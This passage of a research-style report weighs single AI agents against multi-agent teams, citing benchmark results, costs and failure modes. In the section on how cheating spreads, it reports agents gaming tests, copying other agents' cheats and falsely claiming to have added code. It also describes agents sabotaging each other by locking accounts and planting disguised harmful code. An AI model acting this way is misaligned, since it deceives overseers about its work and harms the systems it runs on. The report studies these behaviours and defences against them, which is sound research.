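| MuSiQue (questions that need a chain of facts) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| HLE (very hard expert questions) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

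The abstract of *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* on the ICLR conference website states that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger single models on tasks like those in GAIA. In the full results, however, this team tied with the large model on GAIA, beat it clearly in mathematics and lost narrowly on the other three tests. Letting the subagents reason too raised the team's GAIA score to 24.8%, still less than two points above the large model's.

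The comparison between the team and the small model alone is more impressive. The team did better on all five tests and used between 9,100 and 11,700 tokens per question, while the small model used about 19,500 when it reasoned at length. Żywot and colleagues didn't set equal budgets, but the usual problem with unequal budgets is that the winner used more tokens, which didn't happen here.

But delegation may not be the cause. The single agent reread its whole history at every turn, while the orchestrator worked from a short, organised record of its goals, past steps and results. A single agent could also keep such a record under a ban on delegation. Żywot and colleagues did not test a single agent that had one, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of subagents from the benefit of the record.

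*Do More Agents Help?* also reports results for a workflow in the style of Claude Code, which decides how to organise the work during the task. It scored 66.72% on GAIA, more than 20 points above the next best system, a fixed-role team called Jarvis. This comparison was separate from the controlled ones, so differences in models or tools may account for part of the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an orchestrator that can choose when to delegate will do as badly as a team that has to.

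### How much do the studies disagree?

Most of these findings are compatible. Tran and Kiela gave their agents no tools and asked questions in which each step depends on the last, where a team helps least. The teams that Kim and colleagues tested did much better than a single agent on finance, where the research divides into parts, but much worse on crafting, where the work does not divide that way. Żywot and colleagues used small models that had trouble with long histories and tools. Giving the small model tools without subagents even lowered its science score, from 50.0% to 45.5%. Tran and Kiela's theory predicts that a team will help when a single agent uses its context that badly.

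The one real disagreement is about which part of a team should have the best model. Żywot and colleagues found that subagent size hardly mattered once the orchestrator could reason at length. The team scored 23.0% on GAIA with very small subagents and 23.6% with large ones. Kim and colleagues found that strong subagents under a weak orchestrator did slightly better than the reverse. With two Claude models on BrowseComp-Plus, for example, the first arrangement scored 42% and the second 37%. The findings may differ because of the subagents' jobs, since a subagent that makes one search and reports back needs less ability than one that carries out part of an investigation.

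For a developer with limited computing power, then, banning delegation seems to do little harm to results on step-by-step work, and may even improve them. It seems to do more harm in broad research, although the unequal budgets make it hard to tell how much more.

All of this evidence comes from older models. The newest that Kim and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, and the controlled BenchAgent results use GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The companies' current products run on later models, such as GPT-6.2 and Kimi K3. These can probably keep track of more material, which helps a single agent, but they may also write better instructions for subagents and choose better when not to split a task.

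Training could matter more than the age of the model. Kim and colleagues gave their models no extra training for teamwork and did not tune the prompts for each one, whereas Moonshot trained its orchestrator for the role. A trained orchestrator would presumably not have assigned an agent to look up a recipe that takes one step to find. Tran and Kiela mention a 2026 study of learned orchestration by Zixuan Ke and colleagues, who concluded that the gains still depend on the structure of the task and on how the system checks its answers.

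None of these experiments compared a trained orchestrator with a single agent that had been trained just as much to work alone and used the same number of tokens.

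## What does delegation gain when more computing power is allowed?

A customer may not care whether two systems had equal budgets. If the work is valuable, the customer will pay for many more tokens to get a better answer or to get it sooner. A team is then worth its extra cost if:

Gain in the chance of success × value of success + value of time saved > extra cost

Suppose a bank wants to find out who really owns a company before lending to it. A single agent would use $20 of tokens and a team would use $75. If the team is three percentage points more likely to find the owner, it is worth using whenever the answer is worth more than about $1,800 to the bank, even if the bank is in no hurry, and a mistaken loan could cost far more than $1,800.

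### Anthropic's research system

The best-known early case is the system described in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the research and started subagents running Sonnet 4, a smaller model, to search in parallel. On Anthropic's own research test, this team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team split the task among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

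The 90.2% is a relative gain, not a gain in percentage points. Anthropic graded research answers on a scale from 0 to 1. If this test used that scale, the single agent scored at most 0.53, because a 90.2% increase on anything higher would exceed 1. The test would then have been hard for Opus 4 working alone.

The team also used many more tokens. In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Multi-agent systems therefore used about 3.75 times as many as single agents, a ratio also given in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI attributes many gains of this kind to the extra tokens.

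Anthropic largely agrees, writing that teams work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, the test of difficult web research, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variance in performance. The number of tokens, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

The 80% and 90.2% figures come from different tests, so they don't show that 80% of the gain came from tokens. The 80% figure also measures how well token use predicts a score, not how much the score would rise if an agent used more tokens. For example, an agent that gives up early uses few tokens and also gets the question wrong. Delegation may also help by letting a system use more tokens. The lead agent's context window held 200,000 tokens, so one agent would have struggled to use nearly four times as many, whereas subagents with their own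 windows could do so easily.

Anthropic could have separated the two effects only by giving the single agent 3.75 times as many tokens and a good way to manage them. It found that replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 was a bigger improvement than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget, so a customer can sometimes get a similar benefit by waiting for a better model.

The gain in speed also has two sources. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions by having the lead agent start three to five subagents at once and each subagent use three or more tools at once. If tool calls took up all the time, three subagents each making three calls at once could work nine times as fast as one agent making one call at a time, which would cut the time by 89%. Under a ban on delegation, one agent could still make three calls at once, which would cut the time by 67%.

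### The same model, alone and in a team

By 2026, Anthropic was testing single agents with limits as high as ten million tokens, which makes the comparison with teams more informative. The next table lists BrowseComp scores for five models in order of release. The last column gives the share of the single agent's failures that the team eliminated.

Most of the Claude figures come from system cards, the documents in which Anthropic describes each model's abilities and risks. Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 scores after finding that some agents had reached answers in unintended ways. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for each model, and those for Mythos 5 come from a table by R&D World (2026). The Kimi K2.5 row uses Moonshot's score for a single agent that discards old material.

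| Model | Alone | Best team | Difference in points | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | 78.4% | 3.5 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 4.2 | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 5.3 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.5% | 93.6% | 3.1 | 33% |

The gap doesn't clearly shrink in newer models. It fell to 3.1 points for Opus 5, but Opus 5 already gets 90.5% right alone, which leaves little room to improve, and the team still eliminated a third of its failures. All five models score far above 45%, the level at which Kim and colleagues expected teams to stop helping. Kim and colleagues tested teams under roughly matched budgets, so their threshold isn't a reliable guide for customers who can pay for more tokens.

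The teams in the table differ in design. The best team for Opus 4.8 had no overall token limit. Its orchestrator could not search for anything itself, and it waited for each group of subagents to finish before continuing. The best team for Opus 5 had ten agents that shared the same set of tools and could message one another. Each agent was limited to a million tokens.

Another result for Opus 4.8 comes closer to separating the effect of delegation from that of using more tokens. Anthropic gave a single agent up to ten million tokens and gave five agents up to one million each. The team scored 85.4%, 1.1 points more than the single agent, but a difference that small on 1,266 questions could easily be chance. The main benefit was therefore speed, as the team finished in a fifth of the time. It used more tokens to do so, despite having half the total allowance, presumably because most questions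 need far fewer than ten million.

Even the team that scored 88.5% did only 5% better than the single agent in relative terms, compared with 90.2% better in the 2025 test. The tests and models differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that much of the earlier gap arose because the single agent couldn't use a large budget well, and that developers have since largely fixed this.

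### How much time a team saves

Anthropic found that a team of five Opus 5 agents was 5.6 times as fast on BrowseComp as a single one with a ten-million-token limit, and a team of ten was 5.9 times as fast. The cost rose with the number of agents, but the second five saved hardly any more time.

The team of five finished more than five times as fast as the single agent. Five agents can't speed up the same work that much, so they probably did less of it. Each team member had to stop at one million tokens, while the single agent could use up to ten million on a question it would never answer. Some of the time saved may therefore come from the lower limit for each agent, which a developer could also impose on an agent working alone.

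Delegation helps much less on most questions than it does on average. In its tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic sorted the questions by how often earlier Claude models had answered them correctly, and compared a team of ten agents with a single agent.

| Questions | Median speed-up | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models were right at least half the time | 0.8 times | 2.0 times |
| Earlier models were right less than half the time | 1.6 times | 4.4 times |

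A speed-up of 0.8 means that the team was slower. A team can be slower on the typical question and still halve the total time. Suppose a single agent takes one minute on each of two questions and 30 minutes on a third. The team takes 1.25 minutes on each of the first two, because its agents have to coordinate, but only 13.5 minutes on the third. The total falls from 32 minutes to 16, although two of the three answers arrive later. A customer could save money by starting every question with one agent and calling in a team only if that agent is still working after a few minutes.

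Anthropic's cards also report tests on large software projects. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a working program and its manual, but not the source code, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small text tools to SQLite, a widely used database, and FFmpeg, which converts video. Hidden tests check the result. The table shows how much sooner a team passed 60% of those tests.

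| Model | Agents in the team | Speed-up | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 1.8 times | About the same for both |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 5 | 3.2 times | 7.9 points higher for the team |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 2.2 times | Highest when a lead agent started subagents as needed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 2.0 times | Highest when a lead agent started subagents as needed |

The figures for Fable 5.1 come from its *System Card*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 2.0 from five agents means they could share 62.5% of the work, counting coordination as work they couldn't share. For Mythos 5, the share is 86%.

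This might be a sign that teams save less time as models improve, but Anthropic also changed how it measures time. It calculates each agent's time from the tokens the agent used and the time its tools took, because a busy server would distort time measured with a clock. For Opus 5, the team's time was the longest time of any agent. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic also counted waiting, by moving an agent's time forward whenever that agent dealt with a teammate whose time was ahead. This method is better, but it makes the team look slower.

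A single agent can do most of this work. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests alone, under a somewhat different set-up. Assuming the average speed-up applied, if a team of five took ten hours to reach the 60% mark on a typical program, one agent would need about twenty hours. Many software companies would then get the code the next morning instead of the same night, using fewer tokens.

### When is it better to start again?

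An agent with a large computing budget can use it all on one attempt or divide it among several. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with a system that writes programs and mathematical proofs that the programs do what they should. The software tool Lean checks each proof, so the system can detect when it has succeeded.

The comparison was between a sequential agent and a multi-agent system. The sequential agent writes a program and proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. The multi-agent system splits the proof into smaller statements and gives each to a subagent, all working in parallel. A subagent that decides its statement can't be proved can ask for a change to the program. The system then revises the program but keeps the proofs that still apply.

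A developer with a fixed number of model calls can use them all on one long run, or divide them between two independent runs and keep whichever succeeds. One run is better while the agent is still making progress, but eventually the agent may get stuck on a bad idea, and a fresh start is then more likely to help. Gloeckle and colleagues looked for the number of calls at which two runs become better than one, using GPT-5 on Clever, a set of programming problems with precise specifications. That number was 22 for sequential agents and 1,200 for the multi-agent system.

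A developer with 1,000 calls should therefore use them all in one run if the system is multi-agent, but divide them among many short runs if it is sequential. A multi-agent team benefits from a longer run because its work accumulates. If one subagent proves a statement on call 300, the others can still use it on call 900. Separate runs can't share anything, so each has to solve the whole problem.

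The crossover shows when to start again but not which method solves more problems, so the next table gives the share solved on Clever and on Verina, a similar set of problems. Each sequential agent had 16 attempts of up to 32 turns, or up to 512 turns in all. The teams had up to 128 subagents with 8 turns each, or up to 1,024 turns in all.

| Model | Clever, sequential | Clever, team | Verina, sequential | Verina, team |
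|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 46.6% | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.8% | 34.2% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 59.6% | 41.0% | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 57.8% | 74.1% | 66.7% |

Three of the four models did worse as a team, even with twice the computing allowance. A ban on delegation need not rule out the 16 sequential attempts. One agent could make them one after another, clearing its context each time, and Lean would verify any correct proof. This could take up to 16 times as long, but the score would be the same.

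The team's advantage may appear only on harder problems. The models usually failed when asked to write Heapsort, a method of sorting a list, and prove it correct in one piece. After the researchers divided it by hand into three parts and specified what each should do, a team running Claude 4.5 Opus proved all three, using 215 subagents on the first part, 8 on the second and 134 on the third. If each subagent took ten minutes, a single agent would need about 60 hours to repeat all their work in turn. Gloeckle and colleagues admit the process was somewhat inefficient, so a single agent might not need to repeat all of it. They didn't test a single agent on the three parts, and dividing the problem may have helped as much as the subagents did.

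### A search by 950 agents

In the largest recent example, about 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had found a previously unknown group of enzymes next to a repeating pattern of DNA. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene-editing medicines, as a similar pattern in bacteria. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), one of the agents spotted the repeats by eye.

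If all 950 agents worked the whole time, they did 950 × 21 = 19,950 hours of work. One agent working nonstop at the same speed would need 831 days, or about 2.3 years, to do it all. But it could stop as soon as it found the repeats, which would take about 14 months on average if they were equally likely to be anywhere in the data.

This estimate assumes that the search divides perfectly and that no two agents did the same work. If nine tenths of the agents' time was spent waiting or duplicating work, one agent could do the same search in 83 days. It could also write an ordinary program to discard the least promising sequences first. But even the shortest of these estimates is far longer than 21 hours, so delegation, or something like it, makes a much bigger difference here than on BrowseComp.

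The agents may have had more help than the "only high-level direction" that Anthropic said its scientists gave. In *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more closely than Anthropic implied. The New York Times reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude was not trained on users' conversations and the company's biology team could not read them.

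The dispute affects the estimate of how long one agent would need, as well as who deserves credit. If a scientist's hint had told the agents which tenth of the data to search, one agent with the same hint would have needed 83 days instead of 831. A good hint can replace hundreds of agents. The value of the discovery is also uncertain, because nobody yet knows what the enzymes do.

It is also unclear whether any AI system delegated work. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) describes researchers prompting the 950 agents. If people divided up the databases and started the agents themselves, a ban on delegation would not have affected the search, and each agent could have had a doing-it-yourself objective to examine its own portion. The company with 100 contracts could do the same by giving ten agents ten contracts each. A ban would be a greater disadvantage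 if nobody could tell in advance how to divide the work, because without the ban an orchestrator could send more agents wherever the early results looked promising.

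## What goes wrong when agents delegate?

An orchestrator that delegates to other agents has to explain the job to each of them and then combine their results. Both steps can go wrong, and banning delegation helps to the extent that an agent working alone avoids these failures. But several of them also affect agents working alone, and some can be fixed with less drastic measures than a ban.

### Choices that don't fit together

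In June 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a well-known argument against multi-agent systems called *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). Yan imagines an orchestrator that has to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. The orchestrator asks one subagent for the background and another for the bird. The first misunderstands and starts building a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

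Sending both subagents the original request might prevent the misunderstanding, but the bird and the background could still clash in style. Yan explains that each subagent's actions involve unstated decisions that the other can't see. The 100 contracts would become inconsistent in the same way if ten translators each chose their own English word for a recurring Portuguese term. A shared glossary would settle only the terms that somebody thought of in advance. For decisions that nobody anticipated, Yan recommends giving each agent the full record of what the others did, or simply using one agent that works through the task in order.

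Cognition has since started to use several agents, but it has kept most of this principle. In *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), the designs that work best have one agent that writes the code and others that advise it. One adviser is a reviewer that finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, about 58% of them severe. The reviewer does best when it starts with none of the coder's context. Yan thinks a long history makes a model less perceptive, and that a reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions will question things the coder took for granted. The coder, which knows what the user wanted, then decides which complaints to act on.

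Devin can now also manage other Devins. Yan reports that managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and wrongly treated their subagents as if they had the same information. Subagents didn't pass on discoveries unless Cognition took special steps to make them do so. The company is still working on all of these problems. Cognition sells Devin and gives no scores for a single agent on the same work, so the essay is better evidence of which designs its engineers found workable than of how much those designs improved results.

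### Twenty handoffs in a row

Small losses add up when work passes through many hands. If a job needs twenty handoffs and each succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is:

0.98 to the power 20 = 0.67

A lone agent also makes mistakes, so a fair comparison counts errors in the work separately from errors in the handoff. Suppose an agent does each stage correctly 99% of the time and each handoff succeeds 99% of the time, so that both succeed about 98% of the time. Suppose also that a checker can find and repair three quarters of the failures at each stage.

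| Arrangement | Success at each stage | Success at all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of agents | 98% | 67% |
| Lone agent | 99% | 82% |
| Chain of agents with a checker | 99.5% | 90% |
| Lone agent with a checker | 99.75% | 95% |

On these numbers, adding a checker helps the chain more than banning delegation would. But real failures aren't independent, because a later agent may notice an earlier mistake or build on it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that gave a confident probability because the later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

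It classifies this as inadequate checking, one of three groups of failures that Mert Cemri and colleagues identified in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). The other two are faults in the system's design and agents working at cross purposes. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) explains that experts drew up the list of 14 kinds of failure by reading records of agents at work, and that a language model can then apply it to many more records. The categories are still in use, but counts of how often each failure occurred in 2025 come from models that developers have since replaced. Bad design and poor checking can also affect a lone agent, so only the failures between agents are specific to teams.

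### Agents as teammates

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) studied those failures by giving pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same software, and the two could message each other. The features were compatible but usually affected the same parts of the code. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent adding both features. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

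The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced conflicting edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate, because agreeing on who edits which lines doesn't settle what the code should do. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts. In 42%, one agent clearly stated its plans and the other acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, such as claiming to have added a check that was missing from the final code. In the other 26%, the agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

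Later tests suggest that better organisation can fix most of this. In May, CooperBench (2026) published results for GPT-5.5, including those of a team in which one agent led and both used a task list and shared notes. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 47 of the pairs to test agents that turn lessons from past problems into rules, which the software then enforces.

| Test | One agent | Two equals | Two agents with more structure |
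|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues, January 2026 | About 50% | 25% | Not tested |
| CooperBench, May 2026 | 56% | 51% | 61% |
| Du and colleagues, September 2026 | 55% | Below 55% | 60% |

The last gain over a single agent is only two pairs out of 47, which could easily be chance. In the May test, the shared notes mattered most. Without them, the team passed 15 of 46 tasks, compared with 31 of 50 with the full setup. The lead also merged both features into one version, much like Cognition's single writer. Because of this merging, the lead typically worked for more than two minutes after its teammate had finished, and the team took 4 minutes 23 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds for a single agent.

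Agents also do badly when each holds only part of the information. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test by Anthropic in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other Claude models only 17% to 36%. *Sanzaru* (2026) found a similar gap on bomb-defusing puzzles, where one GPT-5.6 Luna agent solved 90% and three agents with divided information solved 41%.

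Both tests deliberately split up the information, which an orchestrator can often keep together. Even when the information is split, the failure can be avoided. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated a full clinic in which each urgent patient's agent had to find an appointment. Teams running Claude Opus 5 succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for one agent that handled every patient. When the team's agents were told to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, their success rate rose to 95.3%. One agent might also have gained from this advice, but the team failed mostly because it didn't act on what it knew.

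### How cheating spreads

Agents that share everything also copy each other's bad behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that their designs and predictions were fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were told not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it made the wrong test pass, for example by returning the false answer that the test expected.

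When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where each could see its teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
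| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat with no label, and a warning from an honest agent | 21% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents seem to treat an accepted cheat as permission, but they also learn how to cheat from the code. That would explain why a third of them cheated even though the reviewer had approved only one of 172 cheats. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared record helps. Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. In another experiment with unlabelled code and one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings.

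In the first round, 33% of team members cheated, even though there was no code to copy yet. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who didn't get it. A more careful instruction would help here, but a ban on delegation wouldn't.

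The habit of cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the clean context removed most of the effect.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%, but it stayed at 12% where the honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

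Because Vaid changed one feature at a time, the experiments are strong evidence that seeing a cheat makes these agents cheat. We can't infer from them how often this happens in ordinary products, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every problem was impossible to pass honestly, and GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for 80% of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the wrong test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested other models and other cheats and found that an earlier Claude model copied far more than GPT-5.5 did. Many products also send subagents' reports only to the orchestrator, so a cheat has fewer ways to spread than it would through a record that every agent reads.

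Agents working alone can also repeat cheats. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. The best remedy is probably Vaid's proposal to accept work only after it passes hidden tests. A reviewer helps too, though Hu and colleagues found that reviewers sometimes reject honest work.

### Who answers for it, and who pays

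If a subagent deletes a customer's files, the customer can blame the company that deployed it, much as a principal can hold an agent responsible for a subagent's conduct. The company still has to find out which agent and which step caused the failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* describes a line of research on this problem, including one project that trained a separate model to solve it. A lone agent leaves only one record to read, although it may be very long.

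Agents can make the search harder. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same software in three different languages, without telling them about each other. They shut down each other's programs and locked each other's accounts, and some planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. Separate accounts with limited permissions would make both the sabotage and the disguise harder. Newer models also handle the conflict better, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Using a single agent prevents fights between agents, but two people can still give that agent contradictory orders.

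In other teams, nobody takes charge. Paliskara and colleagues had four to sixteen agents, each working for a different researcher, share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for one agent in charge of everything. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. After the researchers added a leader with instructions to rank the jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent.

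Costs can grow faster than anyone intends. If an orchestrator starts five subagents, each of those starts five more, and each of those starts another five, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. At $2 each, they cost $312. Agents that talk as equals also have more conversations to keep up with, since four agents form 6 pairs and sixteen form 120. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents competing for a shared system sent it 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 of them.

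Du and colleagues compared single agents with teams on ten software projects. A single agent fully met 8.2% of the requirement groups and used 3.4 million tokens per run. A team of eight met almost twice as many (16.0%) but used about 13 times as many tokens (45.2 million). Most of the extra token use was avoidable. A more tightly organised team met 14.1% with 4.3 million tokens, and adding enforced rules raised this to 19.8% with 7.3 million. The choice of model also affects the cost. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026), the best run with Claude Opus 4.8 built a messaging app that scored 97 and cost about $654, while GPT-5.5 scored 96 for $138.

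A developer can cap spending whether or not an agent may delegate. A lone agent that gets stuck also wastes money, but more slowly than several agents would, so people have more time to notice.

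## Which tasks can one agent do well alone?

A single agent does best on work that has closely interdependent parts, fits in its context window, is not urgent, and can be checked by a program. Few jobs meet all four conditions, but a developer can assess each condition in advance to estimate roughly what would be lost by banning delegation.

| Property | Question to ask | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
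| Dependence | Does each part need the results of earlier parts? | A team has little to share out, so a ban costs little |
| Size | Must the agent consider more material at once than its context window holds? | A lone agent may do the job worse |
| Deadline | Is the result due before one agent could finish? | A lone agent will be late or leave work undone |
| Checking | Can a program tell a good result from a bad one? | A lone agent can correct itself without a second opinion |

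The 100 contracts are mostly independent of one another, and each fits easily in a context window. One agent needs ten hours and has until Friday. But no program can check whether "indemnify" is the right word, so under a ban the company mainly loses a second opinion.

A ban on delegation can make an agent's work slower or worse. If the work is only slower, people can wait longer or use a faster model. But waiting won't fix an unnoticed mistake in a finished translation.

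Some steps depend more heavily on earlier ones than others do. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises keeping a job in one session when the second step needs the full output of the first and the third needs both. Yet it recommends separate subagents for designing, building and testing a feature, which also happen in order. These recommendations are consistent if the design can be summarized in a short specification, because then little has to pass from one agent to the next. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task probably warrants subagents if it involves exploring ten or more files, or three or more independent pieces of work. Anthropic, which sells the tokens that subagents use, gives no test results to support those numbers.

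A reliable check makes up for a good deal of weakness, because the agent can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then:

Chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 0.2, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89% of the time. Without a way to check the answers, the agent doesn't know which of the ten to submit. It can choose the most common one, but that works only if the right answer turns up more often than any single wrong one.

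### Long chains of reasoning

A ban on delegation does the least harm in step-by-step reasoning. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents did much worse than single agents at planning, and Tran and Kiela found that single agents usually beat teams at questions that require linking several facts.

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) explains why a team of agents running the same model may add nothing over a single agent. The team gives the model a series of roles, such as solver, critic, and editor, and a single agent can play the same roles in turn. At each step, the model receives the same role instructions and history as it would in the team, so it produces the same next message, and the whole record comes out the same. The proof assumes that tools always return the same result for the same input, that the choice of the next role depends only on the visible record,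 and that both systems share any randomness.

The single agent can also use less compute, because it can store and reuse the model's internal calculations for text it has already processed. Suppose a job has 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history. If a separate agent handles each step and processes the whole history afresh, the agents process 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens in total, while the single agent processes 20,000.

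In tests of coding, mathematics, question answering, shopping and travel planning, the single agent did about as well as the teams and cost less. It also matched one team that mixed two different models, but only in a pilot. Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now very old. The proof covers only teams whose members all see the same history, so the critic reads all of the solver's reasoning. This limit matters in practice because one agent in one long conversation can't imitate a team that deliberately hides that reasoning from its critic.

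Teams of agents add little on single maths problems, short pieces of code and brief questions. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) surveys earlier studies and finds that automatically designed teams beat, by at most a few points, a single agent that answers several times and takes a vote. Voting alone accounts for most of the improvement that researchers had credited to debates between agents. When researchers trained several agents together on such problems, one came to dominate and the rest contributed little, much like the serial collapse that Moonshot saw.

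But the same survey warns that these problems are a poor test of coordination. One agent can solve them alone, so they can't show whether coordination would help with harder problems.

### One prompt, but how many agents?

Research mathematics is much harder, and it suits a lone agent in other ways too. Each step of a proof depends on earlier ones, the deadline is usually flexible, and Lean can check the result.

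On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. More than 40% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

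According to OpenAI, one agent per problem produced almost all of its hundreds of new math results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a Scientific American report that almost all the results came from a single agent given a single prompt. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, writes "most" instead of "almost all".

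One prompt from a person doesn't by itself show that one agent did the work, because the number of prompts measures only how often a person stepped in. For example, OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture used one prompt from a person and many agents. The conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years, is that any network that stays connected when any one link is removed has a collection of loops that uses every link exactly twice. The prompt, which OpenAI published, included instructions to use multiple agents "aggressively and dynamically", with up to 64 at a time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that 64 subagents working in parallel finished in just under an hour.

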